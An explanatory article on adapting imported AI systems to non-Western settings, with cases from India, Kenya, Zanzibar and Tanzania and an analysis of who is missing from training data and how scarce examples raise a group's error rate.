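# Adapting imported AI or designing for local context: AI systems in non-Western settings and the gaps in their training data

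## What imported, adapted and context-aware AI systems are

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are programs that learn patterns from large collections of examples and use them to write text, recognise speech and images, or make predictions. Companies in a handful of countries, above all the United States, build most of the systems that people use around the world. An organisation in Kenya or India that wants such a system can use an imported one unchanged, adapt it to local conditions, or design a service around those conditions from the start. These options differ mainly in how early designers consider the place of use.

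In the northern Indian state of Rajasthan, volunteer community health workers known as ASHAs (accredited social health activists) visit households to advise on pregnancy, vaccination and newborn care, after three or four weeks of initial training. An ASHA with a question about a baby's missed vaccine can ask ChatGPT, the general-purpose chatbot of the American company OpenAI, as released and without any local changes. People do ask ChatGPT about health. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, gathered the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in four countries and found that health questions made up 7.1% of conversations in India, 6.7% in Nigeria, 11.6% in Brazil and 5.4% in Pakistan. The participants were paid recruits from a crowdsourcing platform, so these shares do not describe each country's users as a whole. The unchanged chatbot has no information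 about the stock or working rules of the health worker's clinic unless she types it in.

A developer could instead keep the same model and use machine translation to turn Hindi questions into English and English answers into Hindi. This changes only the language, and the translation can be wrong. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot in which the software translated "ASHA", which is also the Hindi word for hope, as "hope" and then could not answer the question. Testers also found the translated Hindi "too pure" for ordinary conversation.

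The ASHABot team, which included staff of Khushi Baby, a non-governmental organisation in Rajasthan, did much more than translate. Their chatbot runs inside WhatsApp, which the health workers already used. It accepts spoken questions and draws its answers from government guidelines and ASHA training handbooks. When those documents hold no answer, the system forwards the question to local nurse-midwives, who supervise the health workers, and combines their replies. It also rejects questions about the sex of an unborn child because India prohibits revealing it (Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026, *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*). GPT-4, an OpenAI model, still generates the answers.

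### The stages of building a system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the development of general-purpose AI as a multi-stage process. Six stages are enough to show where local context can enter that process.

Building an AI system starts with choosing its task, which means deciding what the system takes in, what it puts out and what counts as a mistake. For the last of these, the developer of a tuberculosis predictor has to decide whether it is worse to alarm a healthy patient or to miss a sick one. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024) point out in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the answer depends on values, which people take from their own society.

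Developers then gather data, such as text, photographs or recordings, which people often label by hand. Tanzania's government wanted software to help prioritise road maintenance, but the existing algorithms had been trained on smooth roads in the United States and Europe. More than 95% of Tanzania's roads are partially paved dirt roads. Researchers working with the government labelled a set of Tanzanian examples by hand and trained a new algorithm from scratch.

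Training turns data into a model. The model makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. The predictions improve over a very large number of rounds. For a language model, such as the kind behind ChatGPT, the prediction is usually the next word or piece of a word in a text. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so few health ministries could do it.

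In further training, developers train the model on a smaller set of selected material, such as example answers or people's ratings of competing answers. According to *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2025), a model acquires most of its knowledge in initial training, while the later phase, called alignment, can shift it toward certain preferences.

Testing compares the system's output with correct answers or with a scoring guide that someone has to write. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes a study by Dey and colleagues of a chatbot that gives Indian women information on sexual and reproductive health. The chatbot's dietary guidance lost marks on HealthBench, a standard medical test, because it didn't match a list of fish on the American market.

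In deployment, people use the system with the phones, networks and staff they have. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs entirely on an Android device because health facilities there cannot count on an internet connection.

Harm can start at any of these points. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, sort its sources into six categories that span the whole process. They object to blaming "biased data" for everything, since different sources of harm call for different solutions.

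| Approach | Stage at which the place of use first counts | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged import | None; users make up the difference themselves | ChatGPT for health questions in Pakistan |
| Translated import | Deployment | An English-language model with Hindi translation on either side |
| Import with local further training | Further training | A general model that developers train further on Hausa text |
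| Local service on an imported model | Choice of the task, for the service but not for the model | ASHABot |
| Local service on a locally trained model | Choice of the task, for both | Road maintenance in Tanzania |

In the fourth row, a service that runs on somebody else's model goes through the stages twice. OpenAI chose the data, training and tests for GPT-4 without any input from the ASHABot team. The team then chose its own task, collected its own documents and 197 questions that ASHAs often ask, and had doctors check the answers before release. Almost all the local knowledge therefore entered in the second round.

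### Between import and local design

An *imported system* is one whose makers fixed its data, task definition and tests for one society before people in another began to use it. *Adaptation* means changing a system for a new setting after its makers have settled the main design choices. Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, who studied eight services in seven countries, distinguish between two kinds.

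*In-context adaptation* leaves the model unchanged but changes its instructions or adds a glossary, documents that the software looks up, or translation. Ren's assistant for Zanzibar runs on an unmodified Google model. With the original instructions, its answers to about a third of questions referred users to a doctor, which is little help to a nurse who is the clinician on duty. New instructions to address the user as a clinician and give immediate treatment steps before any referral cut that share to about 3%. The assistant is a prototype that has not been used in the field, and Ren withdrew a Swahili version because nobody had evaluated it. In-context adaptation can also address problems other than language. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026), neurologists traced a model's systematic errors to Western prescribing habits that did not fit Ugandan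 practice, and the researchers aimed to correct those errors using local cases without altering the model.

*In-weight adaptation* is further training that changes a model's internal parameters, or weights. It needs more data, money and skilled labour. The makers of PROMPTS, a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers, used it because the models available to them barely handled languages such as Hausa and Xhosa.

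*Context-aware development* lets the people, languages, institutions and conditions of the place of use shape the task, data, design and tests from the start. The underlying model can come from elsewhere. PROMPTS, a maternal health service run by the Kenyan nonprofit Jacaranda Health, uses free SMS so that it works on basic phones, and follows national health guidelines. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Digital Health Platform on Maternal and Newborn Care* also lists a clinical helpdesk that sorts mothers' questions by urgency and a channel for anonymous feedback. Jacaranda says in MIT Solve's *PROMPTS* that the service's AI is a version of Gemma, a family of models from Google. Classifying PROMPTS as American because of its model would overlook its Kenyan design.

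Some imports come from outside the West. eHealth Africa (2026) announced in March that it and Jacaranda had launched PROMPTS in Kano State, Nigeria, in Hausa and English. PROMPTS is a context-aware service in Kenya, where it comes from, but an adapted import for mothers in Kano. An Indian tool for assessing children's reading, which Varuvel Dennison and colleagues call ReadAI, has likewise become an adapted import in Colombia. Adapting imported systems and designing for local context are best thought of as two ends of a range, and a service can fall at different points on it in different countries.

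A *representation gap* is the difference between a group's share of the people a system serves and its share of the data used to build or test the system. If speakers of one language make up 30% of a hospital's patients but 2% of the recordings used to build its speech software, the gap is 28 percentage points. An *under-represented language* has little usable digital text or speech relative to its number of speakers. Researchers often call such languages "low-resource". Oromo, one of the main languages of Ethiopia, is a likely example. In 2025, a member of the team behind FarmerChat, a farming-advice service, told Varuvel Dennison and colleagues that most models did not support it at all.

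*Group error* is a system's error rate on one group, as opposed to its average over everyone. A low average can hide a high error rate for a small group. For example, if speech software gets 3% of words wrong for nine-tenths of its users and 23% wrong for the remaining tenth, and everyone speaks equally often, the average error rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23% = 5%.

*Exclusion* happens when a person entitled to a service or benefit does not get it because the system cannot admit, recognise, understand or correctly judge them. This can happen even when the model is accurate. For example, if a clinic moves its advice line into a smartphone app, a mother with only a basic phone loses access.

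### "Non-Western", "Global South", "Global Majority" and "WEIRD"

A *non-Western setting* is a place outside North America, Western Europe and similar rich societies. This term and the usual alternatives are all contentious. "Non-Western" groups places by what they are not, and puts together Zanzibar, São Paulo and Rajasthan, which have little in common.

The term "Global South" covers a more definite set of regions. *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy* (Radiya-Dixit and Christin, 2025) gives its traditional scope as Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, most of Asia and the Middle East, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand. Israel, Japan and South Korea are excluded. Some scholars use the term to describe shared experiences of exploitation, which can also include those of immigrants under surveillance in the United States.

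Radiya-Dixit and Christin interviewed 20 scholars and practitioners in AI ethics and policy and identified four objections to the term "Global South". It blurs together countries with different cultures and political systems. People use it as shorthand for being behind in technology and regulation. It suggests technological illiteracy, and it casts whole regions as a market for products from elsewhere. A South African interviewee, discussing China's role in laying internet cables in Africa, said that "their Global South and our Global South [are] not the same".

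Many researchers still use "Global South" because American-centred funders and publications recognise it. Some prefer "Majority World", but that term also lumps very different countries together and may pick up the same overtones, much as "Global South" inherited those of "Third World". Radiya-Dixit and Christin advise writers to name the region, country or community they mean. This isn't always possible, since some evidence exists only for the broad groupings, but a writer describing a study in Uganda can easily name the country.

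Anthony and colleagues use "Global Majority" for people and "Global South" for countries and institutions. They take the first term from the writer Rosemary Campbell-Stephens, who uses it for people who are Black, Asian, Brown, of dual heritage, indigenous to the global south, or "racialized as 'ethnic minorities'". The distinction lets them say that many harms they expect from AI in Africa or Southeast Asia may also fall on marginalised communities in Europe and North America, who would be overlooked if people were grouped only by country.

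The term "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) began as a criticism of psychology. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) cited an analysis of leading psychology journals in which 96% of research subjects came from Western industrialised countries with 12% of the world's population. They also argued that these subjects are often outliers, on measures from visual illusions to fairness. Neuroanthropology's *We agree it's WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* (2010) called this second claim the more controversial. Mihalcea and colleagues apply the term to AI. They say the five adjectives do not quite fit, but they see a similar narrowness in who develops AI and who benefits from it.

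None of these labels describes a uniform group, whether Western or non-Western. Henrich and colleagues found differences between Americans and other Westerners, and between American university students and other American adults. The Indian states of Telangana and Karnataka require teachers to write lesson plans in different formats, so a lesson-planning tool that suits one state can fail in the other.

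### Technology for development before AI

The argument over imported technology predates chatbots. Researchers in information and communication technologies and development (ICTD) had long studied computers and phones in poorer countries. According to a summary by Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, early researchers in the field warned that projects fail when they lose touch with local realities, and that technology tends to amplify existing intentions and capacities but does not substitute for missing ones. For example, a computer may help a good teacher do more, but it doesn't make up for the lack of a teacher.

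One Laptop per Child became the usual example. Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented the project in 2005, aiming to give children in poor countries a laptop costing about $100. In practice, children rarely used many of the laptops, or used them mainly for games. Teachers had no training with them, schools had not adapted their curricula, and basic electricity and internet access were often missing. Even a laptop that worked as its engineers intended could be of little use, because its design assumed a kind of school that many of the children did not attend. In *The Charisma Machine*, her book on the project, Morgan Ames argues that people who put their faith in technical solutions risk overlooking inequality and local context.

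Researchers in postcolonial computing extended this criticism to designers' own assumptions. They argued that design practice often carries Western ideas of what counts as knowledge into other societies and marginalizes other ways of knowing. This criticism is harder to answer than the practical objections to One Laptop per Child. Trained teachers, a revised curriculum and reliable power would have met most of those objections, but people far from the classrooms would still have decided that the children needed laptops.

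## Who and what is missing from training data

The companies that build frontier models rarely publish their training data, so researchers who want to know who is missing from it have to count what they can access: public datasets, picture captions and the languages of websites.

### Measuring the gap

The representation gap is a subtraction, and it works poorly for small groups. If a people make up 1% of a country's population and supply 0.1% of the data, the gap is only 0.9 percentage points, even though the data contain a tenth of what their numbers would suggest. The *representation ratio* avoids this by dividing:

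representation ratio = share of the data ÷ share of the population

A ratio of 1 means the two shares match. The small people above have a ratio of 0.1. For the hospital patients in the earlier example, the ratio is 2% ÷ 30%, or about 0.07.

Each ratio describes one group. To describe all the groups with a single number, researchers use the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when every group supplies the same amount and approaches 1 when one group among many supplies everything.

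If four regions with equal populations supply 2%, 8%, 20% and 70% of a dataset, their representation ratios are 0.08, 0.32, 0.8 and 2.8. The Gini coefficient is the average difference between the regions' shares, divided by twice the average share. The average difference is taken over 16 comparisons, because each region is compared with all four, including itself. The six differences between regions (6, 18, 68, 12, 62 and 50 percentage points) each count twice and the self-comparisons add zero, so the total is 432 and the average is 27. Twice the average share is 2 × 25 = 50, so the Gini coefficient is 27 / 50 = 0.54.

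The Gini coefficient measures only how concentrated the data is, so it would still be 0.54 if the regions that supplied 2% and 70% swapped shares. It also depends on the unit being compared. If each country counts as one unit, the coefficient would be above 0 even if every person on Earth supplied the same amount of data, because India has far more people than Uruguay. It is therefore more useful for comparing datasets or years than for judging whether a single dataset is fair.

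### Who makes the datasets

The broadest count so far comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer collective of researchers. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) examined 3,916 public datasets from 1990 to 2024. They recorded each dataset's languages, original sources, size and releasing organisations, and the country where each organisation is headquartered. Developers often repackage each other's datasets and lose the documentation, so the researchers traced each dataset back by hand, sometimes through a chain of websites and papers.

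The Gini coefficient across countries was 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video. Organisations in North America and Europe made 93% of the text, 61% of the speech and 60% of the video. African and South American organisations made less than 0.2% of the content in each medium. Asian organisations made 39% of the speech, mostly because of YODAS, a very large collection of YouTube recordings, so a single project can change these figures substantially.

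The number of countries and languages in the datasets has risen steadily, but the Gini coefficients for countries have not changed significantly since 2013, and those for languages have hardly changed. Only the distribution of text across language families became more even, largely because of a few big multilingual projects. Most of the newer datasets still contain a single language, so overall concentration stayed about the same.

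These figures are based on where dataset makers are located. If a German university records Hausa speakers in Kano, the recordings count as German. The 0.2% figure is therefore good evidence about who decides what goes into a dataset, but only indirect evidence about whose voices and faces are in it. The text figures also cover only datasets for further training, not the much larger body of web text used for initial training. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that companies' private data could fill some of the gaps, though nobody outside those companies can check.

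### Where the pictures come from

Other researchers have tried to find out where the content itself comes from. *No Classification without Representation*, an early attempt by Shankar, Halpern and colleagues at Google (2017), examined two collections of photographs widely used to train image-recognition software. It traced about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images to a country. The United States supplied 32% of these, and six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60%. In the other collection, ImageNet, the American share was about 45%. China supplied about 1% of the pictures in each collection and India about 2%, although they were then the two most populous countries.

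The researchers then asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. Software trained on ImageNet tended to label these men "chain mail", a kind of armour. The test covered only a few categories, but it connected a gap in the data to an obvious mistake.

Nine years later, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, studied much larger collections of captioned web pictures, of the kind developers use to train image generators. For each of 20 common things, including houses, flags, kitchens and wedding dresses, they took up to a million English captions mentioning it from each of three collections.

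The researchers used the captions to work out the countries. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, first picked out any place names. Software then looked up the closest matches in GeoNames, a database of places, and the model chose a country using these matches and the rest of the caption. This matters for names such as Cambridge, which is a city in both Britain and the United States. A second program discarded pictures that did not show the thing in question, such as a photograph of people inside a house. On 5,000 captions the researchers labelled by hand, 91% of the countries the method named were correct, and it found 93% of those it should have. It did about as well on sentences about ten countries with small economies, including Botswana and Tajikistan, so poor recognition of their place names is unlikely to explain the result.

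The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the pictures that the researchers could link to a country. These three countries have about 5.5% of the world's people, so their representation ratio (share of pictures divided by share of population) is nearly 9. African countries accounted for 3.8% of the pictures and have about 19% of the world's people, for a ratio of 0.2. South American countries accounted for 1.8% of the pictures.

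A country's share of the pictures rose closely with its gross domestic product (GDP), the total size of its economy, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation with population was only 0.26 in the largest collection. Population may not suit every subject, since a landlocked country should have few pictures of beaches, so Basu and colleagues also compared eight of their subjects with outside statistics, such as the number of cars and hotels in each country. On average, about a third of countries had less than two-thirds of the share they should have had. Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti often fell short.

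More than half of the captions, and over 80% of those for kitchens, mention no place. The percentages above exclude these pictures. If Americans seldom write "in America" under a photograph of an ordinary American kitchen, the true American share is even higher, but the captions aren't enough to confirm this.

Captions in other languages shift the balance towards places where people speak those languages. South America's share rises from 1.8% among English captions to 26.4% among Spanish ones, and Japan has the largest share among Japanese captions. Part of the imbalance therefore comes from developers' choice to collect English captions, not from a shortage of pictures.

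More pictures of a country do not necessarily mean more variety, which a representation ratio does not measure. Basu and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct pictures a set contains. A thousand copies of one photograph would score 1. The correlation between a country's number of pictures and their variety was moderate, 0.54 in the largest collection. Norway has more pictures than Mexico, but they are less varied because most of them show mountains, views and bridges.

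### Languages on the web

Language models learn mainly from web text, so the languages used on the web roughly limit what they can learn. According to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, English was the language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026, almost the same share as a year before. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, also from August, reports that English accounts for nearly half of web addresses and that the languages of poorer countries are scarce online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

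Counting pages gives a different result. *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, puts English at only 20% of web pages, barely ahead of Chinese. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 First Run on Tranco Series* (2026) argues that earlier methods favoured English because they did not allow for multilingual websites. A hotel website in English, German and Thai could be counted only as English.

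| Language | Share of websites, August 2026 | Share of web pages, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 49.5% | 20.1% |
| Spanish | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| German | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Chinese | 1.3% | 19.0% |
| Arabic | 0.6% | 3.7% |
| Bengali | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Hindi | Not listed | 3.8% |

The size of the gap depends heavily on whether one counts websites or pages. Roughly 280 million people, or 3.4% of the world's population, speak Bengali. Its representation ratio is 0.03 by websites and 0.4 by pages, so it is under-represented by a factor of about 30 on the first count and two or three on the second. Neither count measures how much text each page holds or how good it is. On the million most visited sites, OBDILCI puts Chinese at 2.8% of pages and Hindi at 0.75%, so a developer who collects mainly from popular sites will find a much smaller share of both languages than the web as a whole contains.

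### How the gap arises

Some people are missing from training data because they are not online. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet and 2 billion do not. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries. A mobile broadband subscription in a low-income country also carries only about a sixth as much data each month as one in a high-income country.

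Internet access is only part of the explanation. In the largest collection that Basu and colleagues studied, a country's share of pictures had a correlation of 0.34 with its number of internet users, far below its correlation with GDP. The link is clearer within Africa, where *Flickr Africa* (Naggita, LaChance and Xiang, 2023) found that internet use had a statistically significant effect on how many photographs with location data a country had on the photo-sharing site Flickr. Even among people online, a small, active minority produces most of the web's content, according to research cited in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), and people from WEIRD societies are over-represented in that minority.

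Other people are online but leave little text behind because they seldom write the language they speak. Software that gathers text cannot collect their voice messages or their conversations in a market. People speak roughly 7,000 languages today, and Longpre and colleagues found 608 in their text and speech datasets combined. Where a rarer language has digital text, much of it is religious. One collection of Bible translations covers more than 1,000 languages, and developers have little other text for many of them.

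More text is lost during collection. A crawler is a program that starts from a list of web addresses, copies those pages and follows their links to new ones. It can miss a site that none of these pages links to. Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archives supply much of the text for language models, has asked speakers of languages other than English to send in addresses that its crawler should visit. It then needed other native speakers to check the suggestions, as Vaughan (2025) explains in *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers*. The size of the problem is also hard to measure. Common Crawl sorts its pages by continent using the endings of their addresses, such as .ke for Kenya, so it doesn't count a Kenyan newspaper at a .com address under any continent.

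After crawling, developers use language-identification software to sort the pages. If the software misidentifies a page in a rarer language, the page drops out of that language's data or ends up in another's. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. More than 80 volunteers, mostly language-technology researchers, labeled the language of real web text in 109 languages, and the team ran eight popular language-identification tools on the same text. The team scored each tool with F1, which combines how much of a language's text it finds with how often its labels are right. Even on the languages they were built to handle, the tools scored between 43.5 and 79.3 out of 100.

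Developers had good reason to think the problem was smaller, because GlotLID, the detector with the widest coverage, scored 96.5 on clean, professionally translated sentences. It scored 68.6 on this web text, although the two tests do not cover the same languages. Because GlotLID was trained on Bibles for many rarer languages, it also tends to pick out religious pages, so the sorted data can contain an even larger share of religious text than the web does. The true scores may be lower, because the team used existing detectors to find pages for the volunteers, and text that no detector recognised never entered the test. Some volunteers had hardly anything to mark because the detectors had found so few pages in their language.

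Developers then filter what remains, and the simplest filter keeps only English. In *about language distribution*, a discussion recorded by Leon-Leee, the makers of one open training set told a user that its Common Crawl part contained only English documents. They discarded any page that scored below 0.65 for English on a language detector. Such a rule can also remove some English, because detectors do worse on non-standard English than on standard English. A page from a forum where people mix English with Hindi may well score below the threshold.

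Many developers also filter for quality. They may train a small program on text they consider good, such as Wikipedia, and keep the web pages that resemble it. Such filters tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas, according to research summarised in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. They also remove minority dialects and under-represented languages, because they treat text unlike their examples as poor. Simple rules, such as a minimum word count, can do the same. The average number of words in a document varies between languages, as *DCAD-2000* (2025) points out, so a minimum that suits English may suit other languages badly. Turkish, for example, often puts into one word what English spreads over several. Developers can set separate limits for each language, as FineWeb-2's developers did for more than 1,000, but the work is slow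 and needs a lot of computing.

Filters for offensive content can remove text about a group as well as text by it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these filters on English sentences from Common Crawl. Of the sentences mentioning Central Americans that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual words flagged 99.3%, while a filter trained on abusive Reddit posts flagged 0.4%. These percentages leave out sentences that no filter flagged, so they don't measure how much of all text about Central Americans would be removed, but they do show how much depends on a developer's choice of filter. Two linguistics students who reviewed a sample would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences in it. The sample included extra cases on which the systems disagreed, so the rate of wrongful removal in ordinary use may be lower.

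Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is material generated by existing models. In the text datasets that Longpre and colleagues examined, synthetic text grew from less than 0.1% of the amount from online encyclopedias in 2020 to 10% by 2024. OpenAI's models were its most common source. Translation tasks appeared in 72% of the datasets of natural text but only 23% of the synthetic ones, which suggests that synthetic data does less for languages other than English.

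A model trained on little data from a country also tends to generate a narrow version of it. Basu and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion v1.3, an image generator from 2022, for pictures of their 20 subjects in particular countries. Real photographs were on average 2.7 times as varied as the generated pictures. The generated Indian cars were mostly old and dilapidated, while the real photographs showed many kinds of cars. Newer generators may do better, but a model trained on these pictures would have had a narrower record of India than the original data held.

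### People, languages and concepts

Training data can include a group of people without their language, or a language without the concepts its speakers use. For example, an Indian newspaper in English adds writing by Indians but no Hindi. A Bible translation adds text in a language but contains little about how its speakers discuss a fever or a loan.

People can also appear in the data without having had any say in it. Sierra Leone and Switzerland have similar populations, yet Naggita and colleagues found 18 times as many geotagged Flickr photographs from Switzerland. In a sample of 2,000 pictures from Sierra Leone, 69% contained people, but foreigners had taken more than two and a half times as many of the pictures as locals. Locals took most of the Swiss ones. The researchers relied on the home towns in photographers' profiles, so a Sierra Leonean living in London and visiting family would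 count as a foreigner. About 90% of the pictures from both continents showed public places. At that rate, there could be some 13,000 photographs of private life from Switzerland but only about 700 from Sierra Leone, too few to teach software much about household objects there.

Data in a single language can also represent some regions better than others. Pictures with Spanish captions considerably improve South America's representation in image collections, but Europe still accounts for 40.9% of these pictures and South America for 26.4%, although South America has several times as many Spanish speakers. Collecting more Spanish data would repeat this imbalance unless developers also checked where the data came from.

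Missing concepts are the hardest to count because there is no complete list of concepts to compare the data against. Shankar and colleagues came across the problem when they asked their helpers in Hyderabad for local pictures to match the labels in the image collections. The helpers struggled with some of the labels, such as "Captain America" and "infielder", a position in baseball. More photographs of Indian weddings might have corrected the mistake with the bridegrooms, since that label already existed. But image-recognition software of this kind can only choose from its list of labels. If the list has no entry for something ordinary in Hyderabad, the software will give it the wrong label, however many photographs of the city its developers add.

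## How too few examples raise a group's error rate

A low average error rate can hide a high error rate for a small group, as in the earlier example of speech software, and it gives developers little reason to fix the problem. Suppose a hospital uses software to read forms from two groups of patients, and the larger group supplies 95% of the forms. If the software makes mistakes on 4% of the larger group's forms and 24% of the smaller group's, its average error rate is 5%.

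Cutting the smaller group's error from 24% to 12% would lower the average to 4.4%, but cutting the larger group's error from 4% to 3% would lower it more, to 4.05%. A team judged only on the average would therefore sensibly work on the larger group.

### How error falls with more examples

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a formula for how a group's error depends on the training data:

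group error ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the number from all groups together. The constants σ² and τ² set how much each count matters, and the exponents p and q set how quickly error falls as the counts grow. The last term, δ, is the error that would remain however much data of the same kind developers added. The formula applies only to groups with some minimum number of examples.

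Both counts matter because groups usually have something in common. For example, software might predict rents in two cities where an extra room adds the same amount but the basic rent differs. It can use records from either city to estimate how much a room adds, but it needs local records to estimate the local basic rent.

An illustration with invented constants shows how differently the two counts can behave. Let error = n_g^(−0.5) + n^(−0.5) + 0.02.

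| Training data | Local examples | All examples | Local error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 100,000 | 5.5% |
| 100,000 more from elsewhere | 1,000 | 200,000 | 5.4% |
| 3,000 more local ones instead | 4,000 | 103,000 | 3.9% |
| 19,000 more local ones instead | 20,000 | 119,000 | 3.0% |

Doubling the whole collection by adding foreign data barely reduces the local error. Even unlimited foreign data would leave it at about 5.2%, because the first term would not change. The first 3,000 extra local examples remove 1.6 percentage points of error, but the next 16,000 remove only 0.9, and no amount brings the error below 2%.

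Rolf and colleagues tested the formula on five real datasets by training models on many different mixtures of two groups. In one dataset, the groups were animals and vehicles, and the models had to tell whether the subject of a photograph moves by air or by land. Training on pictures of vehicles barely reduced the error on animals, and vice versa. The exponents for each group's own examples were 0.47 and 0.54, close to the invented value of 0.5 above.

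For photographs of skin lesions, the exponent was only 0.20 among patients aged 55 and over. Halving the first term takes four times as many examples from the group when the exponent is 0.5, but 32 times as many when it is 0.2. The amount of data needed to close a gap can therefore vary greatly between tasks, and a developer is unlikely to know it in advance.

For book reviews, online courses and incomes, the total number of examples mattered more than the number from the group itself. Software that predicted from census records whether men earned over $50,000 a year had an estimated floor of 16% error, which more records with the same columns wouldn't lower, presumably because the records leave out much of what determines a person's pay.

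None of the five datasets compares countries, so applying the formula to imported systems is an extrapolation. The estimates were also unstable. In one experiment the researchers fitted the formula to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews and used it to choose the mix of genres for a larger collection. On average this reduced the error of the worse-off genre without raising overall error. But for a new collection of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for history books ranged from almost nothing to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the pilot.

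Extra data can even worsen performance, which the formula does not allow for. One of the medical studies combined in the skin-lesion collection contained only benign lesions and supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. Leaving that study out raised performance on patients from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Rolf and colleagues show that a small group should usually have more than its population share of the data, even if the aim is the lowest average error. If the constants in the formula are the same for every group, the best share of the data for each group is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p + 1). For a group with 5% of the population and an exponent p of 0.5, that is about 12% of the data, or a representation ratio of about 2.5. Each additional example from a group reduces error less than the one before, so the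 thousandth example from a small group reduces error more than the hundred-thousandth from a large one. Giving a minority less than its population share of the data can therefore raise average error as well as the minority's own.

### Making scarce examples count for more

Developers who cannot collect more data can change how much each existing example counts. *Reweighting* multiplies the error on each example by its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the data. This is the inverse of the representation ratio, so each example from a group with a ratio of 0.1 counts ten times. On average, this makes the training data resemble the population. However, if the group has only a few examples, one odd or mislabelled case can strongly influence the model.

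In *worst-group training*, which researchers call group distributionally robust optimization, the developer measures the model's error on each group and trains the model to make the largest of these errors as small as possible. Training therefore focuses on the group with the highest error, regardless of its size.

Rolf and colleagues compared reweighting and worst-group training with ordinary training. On the two image tasks, worst-group training reduced group errors more than reweighting did, and with some mixtures of groups it also lowered the overall error. They didn't try worst-group training on the other three tasks. On those, reweighting had little effect on predictions of course completion and income, and it made predictions of book ratings worse. Both methods helped most when one group had a very small share of the data, but starting with a better mixture helped more than either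 method.

This is to be expected, since neither method adds information. If a collection has 20 photographs of kitchens in Burundi and all of them show gas stoves, counting each photograph 50 times doesn't show the model a charcoal stove. Worst-group training has the same limit, because the model may learn to label those 20 photographs perfectly and still mislabel photographs of other kitchens.

Giving a group more weight is more promising when its share of the data is small but its absolute numbers are large. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) gathered 100 billion pictures with their web captions. Seven languages, including Swahili and Telugu, together accounted for 0.8% of the captions. When the researchers raised each language's share to 1%, models became considerably better at matching pictures with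 text in those languages and only slightly worse in the others. Telugu's original share was 0.036%, but that is still about 36 million pictures, which can include plenty of variety.

### Household objects and household income

Most of the evidence on how error rates differ across countries comes from image recognition, and much of it from one collection. The Gapminder Foundation's Dollar Street contains 38,479 photographs of everyday things, such as beds, stoves and toothbrushes, in homes in 63 countries. Each photograph comes with the household's monthly income, which ranges from about $27 to nearly $20,000, adjusted for local prices. Coverage is uneven, with 4,704 photographs from India and 45 from Canada.

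*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries and colleagues, 2019) drew attention to the problem by testing recognition software on household objects. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues cite it in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) as finding that accuracy differed by as much as 20% between regions.

In *Bridging the Digital Divide*, Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023) later used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, to score Dollar Street photographs against their labels. They found a moderate correlation (0.35) between the scores and household income. In the poorest income bracket, which covers around 20% of the world's population, about three-quarters of the photographs scored below 0.25, which the researchers counted as a poor score. Under the label "light source", for example, electric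 lamps from richer homes typically scored higher than kerosene lamps from poorer ones, according to a University of Michigan press release republished by The Good Men Project.

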